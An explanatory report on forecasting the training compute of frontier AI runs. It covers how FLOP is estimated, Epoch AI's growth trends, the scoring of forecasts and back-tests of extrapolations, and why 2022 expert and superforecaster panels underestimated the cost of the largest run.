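# Combining forecasts of AI compute and frontier training runs: markets, expert pools and statistical rules

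## What is being forecast and how accuracy is measured

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. A frontier training run is one that uses at or near the largest amount of compute up to its date, and the largest today use about 10^27 FLOP. More compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models, so many people outside the AI companies, including electricity planners, investors and regulators, want to know how big the next runs will be. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

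Forecast aggregation combines several differing forecasts into one, using a formula or a market. Finding out which method works best requires comparing past forecasts with what happened, which is hard here because companies seldom publish their compute figures.

### From chips and hours to FLOP

Companies train large models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), running in parallel for months. The most arithmetic the chips could do is their number multiplied by their peak speed and the seconds they run. They always do less because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another. The fraction they achieve is called utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* reports that it is typically 30–50% in large runs. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, whose database of more than 3,700 models is the closest the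 field has to an official record.

Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which peaks at 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch assumes utilisation of 0.3 and estimates training compute as 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3, or about 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

When the developer has described the model itself, Epoch prefers to count the operations, which avoids guessing at utilisation. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, of which two make a prediction and four work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3 training data. Multiplying six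 by these two numbers gives about 3.6×10^25 FLOP, compared with the 3.8×10^25 that Epoch AI records.

When a company discloses neither the hardware nor the architecture behind a model, Epoch can sometimes estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. Epoch tested this by holding out known models and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times the true value. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which get part of their performance from extra computation while answering. This limits the method's usefulness, because most leading models are now reasoning models.

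Epoch labels each estimate by how precise it is. "Confident" means that Epoch is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch's example of a speculative entry is GPT-4, which it estimates at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so the 90% interval runs from about 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26. Figures for older models also differ between sources. For GPT-2, released in 2019, Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3×10^21 FLOP, while Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives about 5×10^21.

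Training compute here means the compute used in the final run that produced the model, excluding earlier experiments. Epoch AI concluded that, by this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though probably more if the experiments are counted.

### The largest run and the growth rate in late 2026

In September 2025 the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimated the work at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, but warned that it had relied on public statements from xAI "which are often vague". A year later, a summary of Epoch's findings still named Grok 4 as the record. By October 2026, Internazionale had reported a larger figure, nearly 10^27 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh cites the same number from the New York Times and traces the newspaper's figures to Epoch's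 estimates.

The hardware reports allow a rough check of the "nearly 10^27" FLOP figure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* mentions 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds a duration of 90 to 120 days, for which it cites no source. A Blackwell chip peaks at around 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them would perform 5.8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation and 1.3×10^27 in 120 days at 50%. The figure is therefore plausible, but public information is not enough to tell whether the run fell above or below 10^27, which determines how at least one forecasting question resolves.

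Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The record has recently grown more slowly. It roughly doubled from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, over a year in which the trend would have multiplied it by five. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch fits its rate to the five largest models at each date rather than to the record alone, and either figure could be off by a good deal. Epoch's data may also miss larger runs, since it covers only models whose existence is public, and publication comes some time after training ends.

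### Five quantities that go by the name of compute

The FLOP of the largest run is the most direct thing to forecast, but forecasters often predict something adjacent.

One quantity being forecast is the cost of a training run, but people use that term for two different numbers. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at $490 million, which is the cost of renting 246 million chip-hours at about $2 each. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects investment using the purchase price of the whole computing cluster, which reaches $200 billion in 2030 in its median scenario. Cost grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, more slowly than compute, because each dollar buys more arithmetic as chips improve.

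Other forecasts concern when a training run will cross a compute threshold. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the American research institute RAND, asks in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Such questions are easy to bet on and to score, but the answers omit how far a run fell short of the threshold, since runs of 9×10^26 and 10^25 FLOP both count as "no".

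Forecasters can also predict how many models will exceed a compute threshold, which matters to a regulator who has to inspect them all. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, but a law might well treat them as two.

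The last quantity is the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Much of that capacity is used to answer users' questions or belongs to companies that train nothing near the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Confusing the two growth rates leads to large errors, because over three years a factor of 5 a year compounds to 125, while a factor of 3.3 compounds to only 36.

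### Three ways of arriving at one number

Trend extrapolation continues the past growth rate, usually as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it needs no panel of experts. It still requires judgement about which models to include and where to start the line. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year for notable models since 2010 and by a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. Extrapolated for five years from the same starting point, these rates give forecasts that differ by almost a factor of two. A fitted line also doesn't account for a coming shortage of power or money unless the forecaster adds it.

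An opinion pool combines forecasts from several people, or lately AI systems, using a formula such as a mean, a median or a weighted average. In March 2025, Epoch collected forecasts from 13 of its staff and used the average to check that its scenarios were in line with their judgement. People pool forecasts in the hope that members know different things and make different mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out which formula makes the best use of this, and the formulas can give very different results when members disagree by factors of ten.

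In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 if a 10^27 FLOP training run happens by a given date trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. Nobody assigns weights to the participants. Someone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading against it, and the more money they stake, the further they move it. Traders need to trust the resolution, which is the decision about what happened, made using stated rules and sources. Resolving compute questions often requires waiting for an estimate from Epoch, and organisers have to delay or annul some questions when the data are missing.

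### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a 10^27 run before some deadline. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these numbers, so it pays to check before comparing two studies.)

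The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the run happens and −1.61 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If one person gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.90 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −3.0 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

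Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and worse scores of 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%. A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because even a good forecaster's 80% predictions should fail one time in five. Telling skill from luck takes many questions, and there are few about the largest training run.

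For a forecast of a quantity, the natural measure is the error in orders of magnitude, which is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast was 2×10^26 and the outcome was 10^27, the logarithms are 26.3 and 27.0, so the error is 0.7. At the current growth rate, that forecast is one year behind the trend.

Errors in forecasts of training compute are better measured on a logarithmic scale than by subtracting one FLOP figure from the other. Suppose a forecaster predicts exactly half the true record four years in a row, while the record grows by a factor of five each year. The proportional error is the same each time, but in plain FLOP the last year makes up 80% of the total error. Subtraction also penalizes high guesses more than low ones. If the outcome is 10^27, a forecast of 3×10^27 misses by 2×10^27, while a forecast of zero misses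 by only 10^27. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is the same error in either direction and in any year, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, which is why Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, plots the running maximum of Epoch's estimates that way.

Records still pose problems on a logarithmic scale. A record is a running maximum, so it stays flat for months and then jumps. It also tends to be too high, because among several large runs of similar size, the one Epoch overestimates is the most likely to look like the record. The outcome is itself an estimate, and even a "confident" one may be off by a factor of 3, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude. If one method misses a single run by 0.2 orders of magnitude and another by 0.4, we can't be sure which was closer to the truth.

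### Independent and shared error

Suppose five people forecast a run that turns out to use 10^27 FLOP, and their errors, in orders of magnitude, are +0.3, −0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. The typical forecast is off by 0.2, but the average of the forecasts' logarithms is exactly right because the errors cancel.

If all five members had relied on the same report, and it had lowered each forecast by 0.4, their errors would be −0.1, −0.7, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.3, and the average forecast would be 0.4 too low. The members' own errors also average 0.4 in size, so picking one member at random would, on average, have done just as well as using the pool.

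Adding forecasters does not help much, because averaging shrinks only their independent errors. The average of those errors falls with the square root of the number of forecasters. If each person's own error is typically 0.3, the average of nine such errors is typically 0.1, and the average of a hundred is 0.03. With the shared error of 0.4 included, one forecaster is typically off by 0.5, the average of nine by 0.41 and the average of a hundred by 0.40.

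Forecasts of compute are likely to share a lot of error, because most forecasters use the same Epoch database and growth line and read the same announcements about data centres. For example, anyone who assumed that each new OpenAI flagship would take more training compute than the last overestimated GPT-5's training compute. A poll of a thousand people who all made that assumption would have overestimated it too.

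## Extrapolating the trend in training compute

Many compute forecasters use the same growth line, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet. They list past models with their publication dates and training compute, and take the base-10 logarithm of each compute figure. They then fit a straight line to these logarithms against publication date and extend it to get the forecast.

The model is log₁₀ C = a + bt + e, where C is a model's training compute, t is its publication date in years, and e is its distance from the line. Least squares fitting sets a and b to minimize the sum of the squared distances. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year and doubles about every 3.6/b months. Epoch's factor of 5 a year corresponds to a slope of 0.7.

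### Choosing which models to fit

The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. For all models from 2010 to early 2022, they found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. When they used only the seven models that set compute records after 2016, the interval was 2.3 to 19.3 months, which corresponds to compute growing by a factor of 37 a year at the fast end and 1.5 at the slow end. They advise against fitting a trend to record-setting models because a few outliers dominate the result.

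A forecast of the largest training run needs to account for growth among the largest models, since most notable models are far smaller and may grow at a different pace. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI defined the largest models as those in the top ten when released. Their training compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010, against 4.1 for all notable models. Cut-offs from the top 5 to the top 20 gave similar rates, between 5.15 and 5.44.

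Individual outliers mattered more. Two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used enormous compute for their time, most of it to simulate games. Epoch AI found that frontier training compute had grown since about 2018 by a factor of 4.2 a year without them and 3.3 with them. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 1,300 and 390, so excluding the two programs raises the forecast more than threefold.

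### How wide the interval should be

Epoch's current 90% interval for frontier growth, a factor of 4 to 6 a year, describes uncertainty about the slope. Over five years, that range compounds to growth of 1,000 to 7,800 times. Sevilla and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap. They drew a new sample from their list of models, allowing repeats, multiplied each compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for estimation error, and refitted the line. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the slopes.

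A forecast for one future model also has to allow for that model's own distance from the line. The textbook prediction interval is

forecast ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of models from the line, n is the number of models, tᵢ are their dates, t̄ is the average of those dates, t₀ is the date being forecast, and k is about 1.7 for a 90% interval. Under the root, the 1 covers the scatter of the new model, 1/n covers uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope.

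Suppose 40 models are spread evenly over five years, and their typical distance from the trend line is 0.3 orders of magnitude. The interval is ±0.55 orders of magnitude one year after the data end and ±0.66 five years after. It barely widens, although a forecast for 2031 should be much less certain than one for 2027. The formula assumes that the same line continues, so it leaves out the main way such forecasts fail, which is that the trend changes.

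A trend that fits past data closely can still forecast badly. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the log compute of seven very large models from September 2015 to December 2017 and got a doubling time of 3.0 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.5. The line accounted for 95% of the variation, but over the next four years the doubling time for very large models was 8.7 months.

### Old growth rates and the record of 2025

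OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the start of that trend, took about 5×10^17 FLOP to train, and AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much, or 1.5×10^23. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled about every six months for models in general and, in a separate fit, about every ten months for exceptionally large models.

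The table extends these rates to July 2025, when Grok 4 held the record at 5×10^26 FLOP. The starting points are AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017; the end of the 2022 line for very large models, at 8×10^23 FLOP; and Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch put at 5×10^25 FLOP in December 2023.

| Growth rate | Starting point | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
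| OpenAI, doubling in 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.6×10^31 | 4.7 (too high) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 6 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 7×10^27 | 1.1 (too high) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 10 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 9×10^25 | 0.7 (too low) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 6 months | 2022 line, February 2022 | 9×10^25 | 0.7 (too low) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 10 months | 2022 line, February 2022 | 1.4×10^25 | 1.6 (too low) |
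| Epoch AI, factor of 4 a year | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4.5×10^26 | less than 0.1 (too low) |
| Epoch AI, factor of 5 a year | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 6.4×10^26 | 0.1 (too high) |

Extrapolating OpenAI's growth rate gives a training run 50,000 times larger than the one that happened. OpenAI had not forecast that far ahead, and wrote only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Its description of the past was also sound, since Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months when they refitted the same period with 31 models. The extrapolation failed because those years included a one-off change. According to OpenAI, most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs until 2014, on 10 to 100 until 2016, and on larger systems after that. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with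 the hardware already available, and that growth slowed once larger experiments required dedicated clusters.

The starting point mattered as much as the rate. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend, so extrapolating from it with a six-month doubling time overshoots, while using the same rate from the 2022 trend line undershoots. In 2022, the ten-month rate looked the most relevant for frontier runs, but it did worse from that date than the general rate. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise, since their sample included fewer than 20 very large models.

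Epoch's 2024 growth rates did best, but the test covered only 19 months. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at 3x or 7x a year would also have come within 0.4 orders of magnitude of the actual figure.

Epoch AI estimated the trends a forecaster would have found using only models released before OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020, which allows a longer test. Training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP, the slower rate gives 1.2×10^26 for July 2025, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude too low, and the faster rate gives 5.9×10^27, which is 1.1 too high. Averaging the two logarithms gives about 8×10^26, only 0.2 too high. Pooling helped because one forecast was too low and the other too high, which is partly luck with just two forecasts. Epoch also added much of its data on those years later.

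### From 5×10^26 to 10^27

The same method can date the first 10^27 FLOP training run. The record of 5×10^26 FLOP has to double, which at a factor of 4.5 a year takes log 2 / log 4.5 = 0.46 years, or five and a half months. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the trend therefore reaches 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025.

Grok 4 still holds the record for training compute in Epoch AI's summary, and GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27, first appears in its *Data Insights* in September 2026. The extrapolated trend had reached 2.9×10^27 by then, so the forecast was about 0.5 orders of magnitude too high and at least eight months early.

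Someone who looked at how many chips companies had could have seen part of this coming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in autumn 2025, Epoch's Josh You estimated that a 10^27 run would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had begun the year with about 500,000, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. You did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, so a model whose total compute is close to 10^27 does not settle that forecast.)

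### Mixing growth rates and slowdown dates

A forecaster who thinks the trend may break can include that possibility in a statistical projection, as Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla did for Epoch AI in 2022. They asked how long training compute could keep doubling every six months before slowing to its pre-deep-learning pace of one doubling about every 20 months. They expected this slowdown because spending on training can't grow faster than the whole economy for many years.

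To build a mixture of this kind, the forecaster assigns probabilities to several growth rates and several slowdown dates, works out the compute for each combination, and reports the spread of results. In a simple example with made-up probabilities, compute starts at 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. Growth is equally likely to slow to a 20-month doubling time after one year, to slow to that rate after three years, or to continue unchanged until July 2030. Compute in July 2030 is then 1.2×10^28, 1.0×10^29 or 9.2×10^29 FLOP, respectively.

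Those outcomes span almost two orders of magnitude, even though every case uses the same growth rate. Most of the uncertainty about 2030 comes from the date of the slowdown, which the usual interval around a trend line omits. A mixture is an opinion pool whose members are models instead of people, so it also requires choosing a formula to combine them. The median here is 1.0×10^29, while the plain average is 3.5×10^29 because the largest outcome dominates it. The probabilities have to come from somebody's judgement.

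### Limits on power, chips, money and time

Another approach estimates the largest training run that each scarce input would allow and takes the lowest of these ceilings. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded in 2024 that runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It projected that electric power would run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. This ceiling is close to what the trend predicts for 2030. If compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, it reaches 2×10^29 FLOP at the end of 2029 starting from Gemini Ultra, and in mid-2030 starting from GPT-6 Astra.

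If two independent limits on training compute each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a given size, there is only a 25% chance that both do. The lowest limit will therefore tend to fall below the median estimate for any one of them. Power and chip supply both depend on how much investors will spend, so they are not independent, and the chance that both allow a run is higher than this calculation implies.

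Spending has kept up with the growth in training compute so far. The cost of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power each dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, almost exactly the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that total compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. If each company's largest run keeps its share of the budget, that spending would support training compute growth of roughly 6 times a year at Anthropic and 4.5 at OpenAI.

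The supply of hardware looks tighter. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Epoch AI's data, half the rate of frontier training runs. If both rates held, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has also grown more slowly than training runs, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or by a factor of 3.3 a year.

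Because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, the sites that could host training runs in early 2028 can mostly be identified now. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for 1.3×10^28 FLOP under the same assumptions. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use 2.8×10^28 FLOP by then, about twice what Hyperion could perform in 100 days. Developers could close the gap by linking several sites, training for longer, or using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's peak speed.

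Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. This source of growth is running out, because companies can't lengthen runs indefinitely when better chips and methods arrive while an old run is still going. Without that third, measured in logarithms, annual growth would fall from a factor of 5 to 2.9. Epoch thinks this could slow compute growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. The number of chips already accounts for 40–48% of growth, depending on whether Epoch's breakdown includes the top ten or top five models.

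Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* weighs these limits and still expects exponential growth to continue to 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. It also recognises that growth could rise above the trend if AI automates much of AI research.

### Projecting the number of large models

Epoch AI's 2025 projection of how many models will pass a compute threshold combines trends and limits in one simulation. It first projects the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the investment in hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Epoch AI then takes the distribution of past models' compute relative to the largest run of their time, and adjusts it to fit the number of models it expects near the frontier.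 It assumes that the yearly number of notable models grows by 18% a year. Finally, it draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

Epoch AI's draft median scenario had the largest cluster costing about $300 billion in 2030. Epoch cut this to $200 billion because the power needed to train all the projected models looked unreasonably high. The revised scenario still uses about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, around half of what Epoch expects all AI data centres in the world to have. It gives 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by then, compared with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

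Epoch AI also tested the method by using data up to 2022 to project how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024. The projections were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 when they used data only up to 2019. The 2019 result is encouraging for a five-year horizon that includes the arrival of large language models. But the test extrapolated compute directly, so it provides little evidence about the investment figures that separate the three scenarios.

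### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, projects how many chips the leading company will have, which sets the scale for its training runs. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5 a year. The leading company's computing power would therefore grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, or about 40 times by December 2027, from around 500,000 H100-equivalents to between 15 and 20 million.

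The forecast of the world total can be checked for roughly its first year. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate that the peak 8-bit computing power of all AI chips sold rose by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The forecast was too low by 0.06 orders of magnitude, and Emberson's longer-run rate of 3.3 times a year would have been too high by 0.10. Both errors are small, but they come from a short test of only one year.

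OpenAI is the nearest comparison for the leading company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's data centres used 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, an increase by a factor of 3.2. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so its computing power probably grew somewhat faster than its power use, by a factor close to or above the forecast 3.4. The leading company has to keep up this pace for another two years to reach a factor of 40.

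Available chips may also predict the next record better than past records do. If the largest run had grown 3.4-fold a year from Grok 4, in line with the leading company's capacity, it would have reached 2.1×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. That is 0.3 orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra, while the trend in training compute gives a figure 0.5 orders of magnitude above it.

### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

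People have predicted the end of the trend almost since OpenAI described it. Carey (2018) argued within two months that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov wrote in 2021 that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The largest run's compute had doubled less than once in three years, whereas OpenAI's rate implied more than ten doublings. In a 2022 report summarised by Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser judged the 3.4-month doubling time unsustainable because of cost, hardware and engineering difficulties, and thought a slowdown might have begun.

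They were right about the 3.4-month rate, but anyone who expected the pause to last would have been far off. If compute had doubled only every two years after GPT-3, the record in July 2025 would have been about 1.8×10^24 FLOP, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude too low. The record actually grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. This is the best argument against inferring a lasting slowdown from the past year, in which the record only doubled.

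The reply is weaker now than in 2020, when companies had much more room to increase spending. By the rough estimates that Sevilla and colleagues cite, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train and GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, so the pause came while the largest run was getting cheaper. Grok 4 cost about a hundred times as much as GPT-3. In 2020 a company could resume the trend by renting more existing chips, but the next factor of ten requires data centres that take years to build. A slowdown in 2028 or later therefore deserves more weight than the failure of earlier warnings would suggest.

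## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later expert panels

Someone has to judge how much a chip shortage or a fall in technology shares should change a forecast based on a trend line. A few panels of forecasters have made judgements of this kind about AI training. The most useful one to check is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022.

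### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 80 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 169 participants worked through 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them.

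The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team wrote a summary of its arguments.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about a distant catastrophe in time to reward the forecaster, so on those questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They hoped the debate would bring the two groups' views closer, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence" after months of discussion, with the widest disagreement about AI.

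For questions about quantities, each participant gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The group's forecast was the median of its members' 50% values, and its 90% range ran from the median of their 5% values to the median of their 95% values.

### Forecasts of spending on the largest run

Question 46 asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was $35 million for 2024, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million, and $100 million for 2030. Hadshar (2023) calculated in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the 2024 and 2050 medians imply an average doubling time of 8.4 years, which puts the 2050 forecast at about $300 million. In these forecasts, spending doubles about every four years until 2030 and every 12 or 13 years after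 that.

The experts forecast somewhat more. Their median was $60 million for 2024, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), and about $180 million for 2030.

Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million in July 2025, which is more than the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost in 2050.

The cost of the largest run at the end of 2024 is harder to estimate, because the question included unreleased models. Gemini Ultra took about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, which Epoch thinks cost around $50 million. At the same price per FLOP, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $120 million. Working back from Grok 4, using the usual cost growth of 3.5 times a year, gives $250 million at the end of 2024. The table compares both figures with the forecasts and two simple rules.

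| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Amount | Error if the true cost was $120 million | Error if it was $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2022 | $10 million | 1.1 (too low) | 1.4 (too low) |
| Superforecasters' median | $35 million | 0.5 (too low) | 0.9 (too low) |
| Experts' median | $60 million | 0.3 (too low) | 0.6 (too low) |
| Trend extrapolation from 2022 | $120 million | 0.0 | 0.3 (too low) |

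The errors are in orders of magnitude. The no-change figure is $10 million, which several teams believed was the cost of the largest runs in 2022. The trend figure starts from the same amount in October 2022 and grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. That rate combines the six-month doubling time for training compute that Sevilla and colleagues published in February 2022 with chips getting cheaper by a factor of about 1.26 a year.

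Both panels were more accurate than an assumption of no change but less accurate than extrapolating the trend. The comparison slightly favors the trend, because a forecaster in 2022 could also have chosen OpenAI's much faster growth rate from 2018 and overshot by a wide margin.

The tournament also asked about the price of computing power. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for 2024 into 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar. By 2023, Epoch already put the best available chips at 4.2×10^18 FLOP per dollar, which is six times the median and outside the panel's 90% range. Some participants had used old price data and so unknowingly forecast that chips would become more expensive.

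Nobody in the tournament forecast training compute directly, but multiplying the two medians gives an implied forecast. For 2024 it is 2.5×10^25 FLOP, 0.3 orders of magnitude below Gemini Ultra. The small error is mostly luck. Real training runs get far less arithmetic per dollar than a chip's price and peak speed suggest, so the panel's low figure for chips was close to what companies got. The implied forecast soon becomes too low. If prices fell at the average rate the panel implied, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2×10^26 FLOP, less than half of what Grok 4 used in 2025.

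### Why the forecasts were low

According to the teams' summaries, which Hadshar quotes at length, most forecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. A minority started from what a company or government could afford to pay and expected spending to rise quickly towards that amount.

Among those who chose the modest multiplier, one team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure" and said that AlphaZero and PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, had cost about the same. Another noted that OpenAI's 2018 trend implied a run costing $0.2–1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Others mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or thought researchers would avoid experiments lasting more than a few months.

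The most technical argument was about data. In 2022, DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that text would soon run short and that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". GPT-4 used roughly 35 times as much training compute as Chinchilla.

The teams were right that the 2018 trend had failed, but they wrongly treated its failure as evidence that spending had levelled off. A slower but still very fast trend fitted the data better. If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI had already spent more than the $35 million forecast for 2024 two months before the tournament closed, because GPT-4 had cost it $50 million by August 2022. Participants could not have looked up this cost because OpenAI had not announced the model.

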